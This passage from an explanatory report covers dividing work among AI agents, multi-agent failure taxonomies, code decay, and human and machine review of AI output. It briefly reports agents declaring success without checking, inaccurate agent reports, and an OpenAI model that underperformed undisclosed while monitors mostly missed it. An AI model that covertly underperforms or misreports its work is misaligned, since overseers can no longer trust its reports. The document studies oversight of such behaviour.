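Splitting also uses more tokens, partly because every call needs its own instructions. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to compare step-by-step reasoning in a single reply with methods that plan the work and carry it out in separate calls. On school mathematics problems, the single reply scored 93% and the two planning methods scored 91% and 92%. On a writing task built around trivia questions, the single reply scored 50% and the planning methods scored 63% and 64%. One planning method used ten times as many tokens on the writing task as the single-reply method that used the most. The other used about four times as many across the tests.

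They therefore built a system that chooses a method for each question and switches to another if a model's confidence in the answer is low. It settled on a single reply about 85% of the time. In a separate test, using a larger model to carry out a plan improved the results more than using a larger model to write it.

Giving a model several tasks at once has drawbacks too. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined problems that models had already solved one at a time. Models, including Claude Opus 5, did worse as the number of problems in a prompt grew, and they spent fewer reasoning tokens on each one without being asked to. But by measuring which problems could safely share a prompt, the researchers used 43% fewer tokens on average than with one problem per prompt, with no loss of accuracy. The company could do the same with the forty steps of the billing job, for example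 by trying several simple replacements in one call and giving the refund function its own call.

Splitting can save money if it makes the steps easy enough for cheaper models, as in MAKER's run. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a surrounding program took over part of the work, and nine models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Claude Fable, then scored nearly the same on four of five tasks. The fifth task, naming a shape from its description, could not be split. The smallest model got 67% of the names right, one with 14 billion parameters got 89%, and Claude Opus and Fable got them all.

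## Dividing open-ended work among agents, and where the parts fail to fit

MAKER's developers knew how to divide the Towers of Hanoi into moves before the run began. Most large jobs have no known division like this, so a person or a model has to decide what the parts are, settle what passes between them and join the results. Programmers call the agreement about what passes between two parts an interface. In the billing job, one interface might require every function to take and return money in whole cents.

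These duties often go to different agents. A planner divides the work, several workers each do a part, and a checker tests the results. For the billing job, the planner might have one worker write the shared conversion function, then give invoices, discounts, refunds and failed payments to four others that work at the same time. Each worker has its own context, so the details of the discount code don't distract the agent that writes the refund code, but that agent also can't see what the invoice worker decided.

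### An error that no single part contains

Suppose a customer buys three items at $12.20 each, with 7% sales tax. The tax on one item is 85.4 cents. The invoice worker's code rounds this to 85 cents per item and charges $2.55 in tax. The refund worker's code calculates tax on the order total, gets 256.2 cents, and rounds to $2.56. Both functions return whole cents, as the interface requires, and both pass their own tests. If the customer returns the whole order, they get back a cent more than they paid.

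A reviewer could read the refund function carefully and find no mistake, because rounding once per order is a sensible rule. The fault is in the plan, which specified the rounding unit but not when to round. A test will catch the fault only if it invoices an order, refunds it and checks that the balance is zero. This company could also compare the new refunds with past ones, which a company writing its first billing system wouldn't have.

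Dividing work into more parts creates more pairs that could conflict. Five parts form 10 pairs and forty form 780, although most pairs are unrelated. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole system.

### A list of the ways agent teams fail

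In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types, called failure modes, in three categories:

| Category | Examples | A case in the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task description, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | The plan doesn't say when to round |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning | The refund worker guesses the rounding rule instead of asking |
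| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking the result badly | The checker never refunds a new invoice |

Three people first labelled 15 runs independently for 14 failure modes and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then labelled all 1,642 runs from seven systems. Because the three people labelled so few runs, their agreement on the rarer failure modes is uncertain.

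The list of failures also depends on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep information private. Some of their failures are not in MAST. MAST also lists repeated steps and lost conversation history, which do not apply when each agent has its own context.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a verification failure spread through a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

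In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST to label 310 runs in which an agent had to find the cause of an outage in a simulated company's IT systems. Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent named.

| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
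| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Bad verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models, and was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Gemini often found the right signals but declared success without confirming them. Kimi K2's reasoning and actions didn't match in 92% of its failures, and it often stopped too early or failed to recognize when it should stop. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation history in 24% of its runs, which Gemini never did. Some apparent faults, such as repeating steps, were harmless. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, and an engineer also checks the same reading several times to see whether a repair is holding.

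These results offer little evidence about teams, because each run had only one agent. Sebin and colleagues also don't say who or what assigned the labels, and they list bad verification among the fatal failures in one place and the recoverable ones in another. The link between bad verification and failure is also partly circular, since an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer has, almost by definition, checked it badly. Their main advice, to have the scaffold require evidence from a tool (such as a cleared alert) before it lets a run end, is still sound. They report that in earlier work better prompts improved results by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding an agent that summarises the state of the work, improved them by up to 53%.

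### One agent against several

A team of agents usually uses more resources than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same and varied only the model and the way the agents worked together. It covered 260 combinations, with up to nine models on six benchmarks.

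They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system combines their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines it. Agents in a decentralised team debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers also communicate directly.

| Kind of work | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
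|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The teams gained most on financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while another read news about it and a third judged the effect on its operations, all without waiting for each other. In Minecraft crafting, by contrast, each action depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

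Dividing the work lowered results by an average of 0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, though some gains and losses were large. Albayaydh and colleagues similarly conclude that coordination overhead often erases the benefits of collaboration.

The best-supported finding in the Google study is that a team helps less when one agent already does well. Gains tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, although decentralised teams still raised the score on office tasks from 63% to 66%. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out combinations. However, it was much less able to predict the success rate on a kind of work that was not in the data used to fit it, which limits its use to a company with a new kind of job.

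The study's error multipliers, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, estimate extra work in the agents' transcripts, not wrong answers. On average across the study, independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The multiplier didn't predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

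Orchestrators were good at noticing what workers had left out. The omission rate was 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Accumulated rounding and unit-conversion mistakes fell less, from 20.9–24.1% for single agents to 18.3% in centralised teams. They rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams because rounding errors spread from one agent to the next.

Teams and single agents had equal budgets in these tests. Runs averaged only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, and a centralised team needed 27.7 turns where a single agent needed 7.2, so each worker had little left for its own part. A company willing to pay for more computing might see better results from a team. The tasks were also much smaller than the billing job. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. The strongest models in the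 study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Teams of agents can take on far larger projects when the computing budget isn't fixed, though nobody has compared their results with a single agent's. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

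The team had no planner. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and chose the next task that seemed most obvious. It claimed the task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose again. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began with an empty context. The agents kept progress notes so that they could tell where the work stood at the start of each session.

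Compilers have large public test suites, so at first each agent could work on a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program. Progress stopped when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down to a few of them. The agents could then fix different bugs in parallel. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, like the invoice and refund code in the billing example,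 and finding them took another round of tests.

He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. He shortened the test output so that it wouldn't fill the agents' contexts, and added a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests because agents would otherwise spend hours running them. He also assigned some agents to specific jobs, such as merging duplicated code, criticising the overall design or writing documentation.

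The compiler still relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, which produce the final runnable program, were buggy. The programs it compiled with every optimisation switched on were less efficient than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

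Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). He thinks design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding. The project was also unusually well suited to agents because it had decades of public tests and a finished compiler whose behaviour they could copy, neither of which most new products have.

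### Hundreds of agents write a browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, worked out its division of labour by trial and error. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that its agents first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks with a simpler method helped, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The compiler team's agents, also equal in status, did better, perhaps because failing tests repeatedly directed them to the next hard problem.

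Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker did one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began afresh. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it held up the other agents and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

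With this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that the agents made the vast majority of the changes themselves. But Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected imperfections, so the volume of code is weak evidence of quality. In another Cursor experiment, closer to the billing job, agents replaced one user-interface library with another throughout the company's own product. This took over three weeks and added 266,000 lines. The new code passed the automatic tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

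Planners can also clash. The Decoder reports that this happened in a later, faster version of the system, where two planners had no information about each other's work. Cursor called the problem "split-brain design". The Decoder also reports that cheaper models could do most of the coding if the strongest models did the planning. In the Google study's web-research tests, by contrast, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The kind of work may explain the difference, because a good plan can leave a coder with a small, precise task, while a worker searching the web still has to judge each page.

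### Code that decays as it grows

Software is rarely finished when the first version works. If a company later adds gift cards, subscriptions and a second currency, an agent will have to build each one on code that agents wrote earlier.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of repeated extension on 36 problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. An agent that writes special code for Python at the first stage has to rewrite much of it when the other languages are added. The agent starts each stage with an empty context and its own earlier code. It never sees the tests, which also cover everything from earlier stages.

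The researchers measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A program made of many small functions scores near 0, and one that does nearly everything in a few huge functions scores near 1.

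Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model handled seven options with seven nearly identical blocks of code instead of writing one shared function.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, against 0.68 in the agents' code, and rose in 53% of them. It grew five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as per change in the human projects, but this comparison is rough because a stage adds a whole feature, while a change to a mature project may be much smaller.

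Agents in SlopCodeBench failed many tests as their code got worse, though people sometimes describe this decay as happening while every change passes. The benchmark scores decay separately from the tests. The best model in the original study, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of stages, and no model completed a whole problem. That standard is strict because one early mistake counts against every later stage. Without the tests from earlier stages, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages, and on the core tests alone it passed 66.8%. Across models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, while the cost per stage more than doubled. The later stages may be harder, so the benchmark doesn't establish how much of this drop the decay caused.

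Newer models have made little progress on the strict measure. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. Its code is much less repetitive than GPT-5.5's, and its verbosity of 0.16 is slightly below the human average. But its erosion is higher than GPT-5.5's, at 0.56 compared with 0.49.

Telling agents to write cleaner code helped at the start but usually didn't slow the decay. With instructions that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also passed every test at fewer stages, 18 instead of 29 (9.2% instead of 14.8%). The study didn't test a separate clean-up between stages, like the one Carlini assigned to some of his agents. Orlanski writes that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction, so different models may need different clean-ups.

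### When dividing the work pays off

The interfaces have to be stable before many agents rely on them. The billing company could first have one agent write just enough of the new code to invoice, charge and refund one simple order. The question of how to round would then come up while only one agent needs the answer. That agent could put the rule into a shared function, which is safer than a written instruction because the other agents can call it without interpreting it.

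The whole system also needs its own tests. Carlini's method with GCC would work here if old and new code can run side by side. The company could rerun a month of billing with one new part at a time and the old code for the rest, then with each pair of new parts. Five parts would take 15 reruns. Forty would take 820, or about 14 hours at a minute each, which is still practical. These reruns would catch wrong amounts, but the company would have to look separately for copied code and overgrown functions.

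Some discoveries will make the original plan wrong. Halfway through, a worker might learn that the new library can't partly refund a discounted order. The worker needs a way to report this, and the planner needs the authority to change an interface and reopen parts that had already passed. If thirty finished parts use that interface, all thirty need testing again, so it makes sense to try the riskiest parts first. If such discoveries keep coming, the parts depend on each other too much to be split among agents, and one agent that can see all the work may do better than a team, as one did in Minecraft.

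## How well people catch errors in what models produce

Suppose a programmer reviews each of the forty steps of the billing job before the agent goes on. With 95% step accuracy and no review, the job would succeed 13% of the time, as calculated earlier. If the programmer catches half the faulty steps and has them fixed, the success rate rises to 36%. If they catch nine in ten, it rises to 82%.

A reviewer has to understand the request, read the output, test it and decide whether to accept it. An error can get through at any of these stages. In the sales tax example, if the company's rule is to round once per order and the agent's refund function rounds each item, a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. A reviewer who knows the rule may skim past the line that breaks it. The tests may cover only single-item orders, where both methods give the same amount. And a reviewer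 who has a doubt may still approve the function because thirty other steps are waiting.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research showing that most of the defects code reviewers find concern how easy the code is to understand and change, and don't affect what it does. Comments on those defects are useful, but a long list of them doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether the code produces the right results.

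### Short changes and long ones

In a 2017 experiment, Baum and colleagues had 50 people, mostly professional developers, each review three changes to the code of a text editor. They had planted bugs in all three. Everyone reviewed a short change first, then two longer ones in random order.

| | Short change | Longer change | Longest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Planted bugs | 3 | 10 | 9 |
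| Average share of bugs found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Review time per line | 16 seconds | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |

Some bugs are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared one type of bug that appeared in both the short change and the longest one. In these bugs, the code passes values to a function in the wrong order, such as a column's new position where the function expects the old one. Reviewers found this type of bug 76% of the time in the short change and 32–40% of the time in the longest.

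Reviewers spent longer on the long changes, but not nearly long enough to read every line as carefully as in the short ones. Review time was the best predictor of how many bugs a reviewer found. Reviewers found the same share of bugs in the 490-line change as in the 233-line one, though the longer change had simpler code.

Because the short change always came first, tiredness could explain some of the difference. People spent 30 minutes on their first long review and 21 on their second, and the average number of bugs they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. But they caught the swapped values about as often in either position, so tiredness is probably not the main reason. Of the 92 people who did the short review, 42 didn't finish the other two. If the ones who stayed were more diligent than average, ordinary reviewers would do even worse on long changes.

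Splitting a change into parts doesn't necessarily have the same benefit as giving reviewers less to read. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students the same change of about 100 lines, with three planted bugs. Half received the change in one piece. The other half received it in two parts, one adding a new feature and the other reorganising existing code. The first group found 20 of a possible 42 bugs and the second found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Both took about the same time. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one. A hundred lines may already be short enough for a reviewer to handle, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. But the company would be in the same position as the second group, because it has to read all the new billing code however the code is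 divided.

In a long change, reviewers also spread their attention unevenly. Review software usually lists files alphabetically, and people tend to start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two types of bug and switched the positions of the files containing them. For one type, the odds that a reviewer found the bug were 64% lower when its file came last. If reviewers found such a bug 60% of the time in the first file, they would find it 35% of the time in the last. Position made no difference to how often reviewers found the other type.

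Records from real projects are consistent with this, although they can't establish causation. Rahman, Codabux and Roy studied 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) in *Does Order Matter?* (2026). The odds that any one file received a comment were about 8.7% lower for each additional file in the pull request, which works out to about 60% lower for ten more files. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined the Chromium OS project and found that the number of folders a change touched was the best of nine predictors of whether reviewers missed a security defect.

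Very small changes seemed riskier than medium-sized ones in the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied. They counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, over 60% of files in changes of two or three files were buggy, compared with 35% in changes of ten files and 59% in those of more than twenty. They suggest that a tiny change may not give a reviewer enough context, but small changes may also be more common in code that already needs frequent repairs. The measure is also crude, and the overall link between size and bugs was weak.

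### Where the usual size limits come from

Google's *Small CLs* is probably the best-known guidance on how large a code change should be for review. A CL, or changelist, is one self-contained change. Under the guide, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but the reviewer decides and may reject a change for its size alone. The number of files also matters, so 200 lines may be fine in one file but too much across fifty. These are rules of thumb from experience, and the guide gives no figures for the share of errors reviewers catch at these sizes.

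More exact numbers often come from companies with products to sell. DeployHQ's *Google's Code Review Playbook, Translated for Teams That Ship Daily* attributes a target of under 200 lines to Google, but that target doesn't appear in Google's guide. DeployHQ also mentions a "400-line threshold" of its own. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) found very little quantitative guidance on the subject.

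The popular claim that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code has a similar origin. It comes from a press release by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists the press release among its sources, along with another post that gives the same number for "bugs", although an issue in a code review may be only an awkward name.

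### Small pieces of AI output

People also miss errors in very short outputs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a test of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers use assertions to check a function's result. Some researchers have proposed that people review a model's assertions instead of all its code, because they would have much less to read.

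Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion written by an older OpenAI model. They judged whether each assertion was right for its function. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not their answer was right. Neither programming experience nor experience with language models predicted who did well.

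The hardest example involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion failed to remove repeats from the first list, so it would have rejected a correct result. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct version.

In a follow-up, ten people reasoned aloud as they worked. Most compared the assertion with the description point by point, which works well when a requirement is missing but less well when every requirement seems to be there and one is subtly wrong. People spent longer on average when they rejected a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds).

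All the assertions were short, so these results don't rule out an effect of size. There is little direct evidence on whether people catch more errors in small pieces of AI-written work than in large ones, because the controlled experiments on size used human-written code with planted bugs. It is reasonable to expect long AI-written changes to be harder to check too, but the drop from 59% to 35% may not apply to them.

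### Explanations and confidence marks

Agents usually explain their work. Kaufman and Murali tested whether explanations help reviewers by adding comments to some of the assertions. Accurate comments didn't improve people's judgement, though people spent about 20 seconds longer on each item. When comments left out part of what the assertion did, people judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, and their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The comparison with no comment is only suggestive, but incomplete comments clearly led to worse judgements than accurate ones.

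Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting a machine's output when it should have been rejected. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, right or wrong. Making people work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but took more effort. A reviewer of the refund function could do this by working out two or three refunds by hand before opening the code.

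Marking how confident the model was has a weaker record of helping people catch errors. Some tools highlight the words or symbols to which the model gave a lower probability, but in one of the experiments this highlighting didn't change what programmers did. Confidence marks can help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. In the Princeton group's customer-service tests, most agents' stated confidence did this no better than chance.

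*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, of whom only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one said they had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. More careful readers reported this less often, but the survey relies on people's own accounts of how carefully they read.

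### Many approvals in a row

An agent may ask for permission before every command it runs, so one long job produces dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, the company had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

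Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Habit or tiredness seems to matter, although testers with long sessions may also have differed from the rest. But they are a small part of the problem, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also used the study to support a new default setting that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. In an online game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, people missed a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, compared with 86% in Anthropic's study. The game's players presumably knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers were trying to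 finish another task. Some of the game's questions were also ambiguous, so its figure is rough.

Users treat plans differently from commands. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that they don't approve every plan out of habit, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, because plans may need changing more often. The billing company might make better use of a programmer's attention by asking for one decision about how to handle rounding than by asking for forty about whether the agent may edit a file.

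As agents produce more code, each line tends to get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines have fallen in open-source AI research projects, for both human-written and AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. Catch rates measured in experiments don't apply to unreviewed work. When people did review the pull requests, they often steered the agent instead of examining its code independently.

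### Fluent answers and reports of success

In human work, careless writing often signals careless thinking, so a reviewer can look harder at the messy parts. This approach is much less useful with a language model, which produces wrong answers in the same clear prose and tidy code as right ones. In the survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 71% of respondents had received code that was valid but did the wrong thing. Respondents who read less carefully were also more likely to accept code because it looked right.

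For a related reason, an agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is correct. The model writes the report from its context, so any mistake recorded there ends up in the report. A report of success is informative only if agents make it less often when they have failed than when they have succeeded. In the grid-filling task described earlier, more than a third of the runs that agents declared finished contained a wrong value.

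*Between the Commits* (2026) checked the accuracy of what Claude wrote during the development of one program built entirely by AI. Claude's statements were 94% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, 89% accurate when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79% accurate when it proposed a change to the design. About one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. A reviewer can therefore trust "the function is in this file" more than "this change will fix the rounding", though the second claim is usually more important.

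The agent may also leave out information it has about the quality of its work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

Tests that an agent writes and runs are better evidence than its summary, because someone else can run them again. In the program that *Between the Commits* examined, 14% of the checked coding events introduced an error, and tests written by the same AI caught such errors before they entered the code's permanent record. But if an agent misunderstands how a company rounds its invoices, its tests will probably expect the wrong amount too. Comparing the program's output with the company's past invoices can reveal that mistake.

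### Machines as reviewers

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. Those models are long out of date, but having one model review another's work has become common.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three recent models as reviewers of 90 code changes that agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but by a stricter standard 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

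| Reviewing model | Wrong changes caught at low effort | Wrong changes caught at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

The improvement for Sonnet could be due to chance. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct change in 27 of 315 reviews (8.6%). When they rejected a wrong change, they usually named the actual defect.

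The stricter tests reject about 17 in every 100 Django changes that pass the ordinary ones. A reviewer with a catch rate of 55% and the average false-alarm rate would reject about nine of those 17 wrong changes and seven of the 83 correct ones. About 9% of the changes it accepted would still be wrong. The programmers would have fewer errors to find, but nearly half of the rejected changes would have been correct.

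The reviewers' task was deliberately hard, since the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious errors. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks, so some of the reviewers' misses may not be real mistakes. The lead author develops a tool for reviewing AI-written code.

Machine reviewers are much better at catching familiar errors than at catching code that breaks an unstated convention. In small experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Other bugs broke a convention that the code didn't reveal, for example by applying one flat tax rate where the rate should rise with income. Detection of these bugs by four models from three developers ranged from 0% to 100%. A company's rounding rule is a similar convention, and neither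 a machine reviewer nor a programmer new to the company can check it reliably unless someone writes it down.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that software projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. Adoption rates don't measure how many errors reviewers catch, because developers may ignore a good suggestion from an AI or adopt one that only changes the style. But each suggestion takes time to read, and adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did.

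### Whether a person and a machine do better together

If a person catches 35% of errors and a machine catches 55%, and they miss errors independently, the two together catch 71%. They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors.

Anthropic's study gives a rough idea of how much human review adds to an automated check for dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so adding their refusals would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. The testers were inattentive, and the check was built for this job, so the result is weak evidence of how much a programmer carefully reviewing the billing code would add. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

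AI reviewers may be more useful for checking material that people don't check at all. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published research papers. Several said the AI had examined the underlying code, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it.

Hardly any recent work directly measures how well people and AI review code together. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and both together, and warns that AI help might encourage shallow reviewing. A programmer who knows that an AI has already approved the refund function may read it less carefully. If the AI reports a fault, the programmer has to judge another piece of AI output, with the same difficulties as in the assertion experiment. The company could reduce both risks by having the programmer check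 a few refunds and record a verdict before seeing the AI's review.

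## How large a part to review, and what review costs

The billing company has to decide how much work the agent should finish before a programmer reviews it. A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows what that choice affects.

Suppose the agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a constant failure rate. It gets the eight-hour job right half the time. If the company divides the job into eight one-hour parts, the agent gets each part right with probability 2^(−1/8), or about 92%. Splitting alone leaves the chance of getting all eight parts right at 50%.

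Now add a reviewer who never rejects correct work but catches only a share c of faulty work. The agent starts again on anything the reviewer rejects, until the reviewer accepts it. If a single attempt is right with probability q, accepted work is right with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c)).

If the reviewer catches 80% of faulty results, then out of 100 attempts at the whole job, the reviewer accepts all 50 correct results and 10 of the 50 faulty ones. An accepted job is therefore right 50 times in 60, or 83% of the time. If the job is split into eight parts and each is reviewed, each accepted part is right about 98% of the time, and all eight are right 87% of the time.

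| How the agent does the job | Catch rate | Work done, including rework | Accepted job is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 80% | 13.3 hours | 83% |
| Eight parts | 80% | 8.6 hours | 87% |
| Whole | 50% | 10.7 hours | 67% |
| Eight parts | 50% | 8.3 hours | 70% |

The hours are how long the work would take a person, and an agent would finish it faster. Small parts reduce rework at either catch rate, because a rejection means redoing one hour of work instead of the whole eight-hour job.

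But if the catch rate stays the same, splitting the job into smaller parts barely improves the final result. With an 80% catch rate, the finished job would be right only 87% of the time, even if the company cut it into thousands of parts. Splitting doesn't change how many errors the agent makes per hour of work, and the reviewer still misses one in five of them.

Reviewing a job in parts improves quality a lot only if reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in small parts than in the whole job. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors in a one-hour part but 50% in the whole job, the accepted job is right 87% of the time when reviewed in parts and 67% of the time when reviewed whole. With the catch rates that Baum and colleagues measured, 59% for short code changes and 35% for long ones, the figures would be 75% and 61%.

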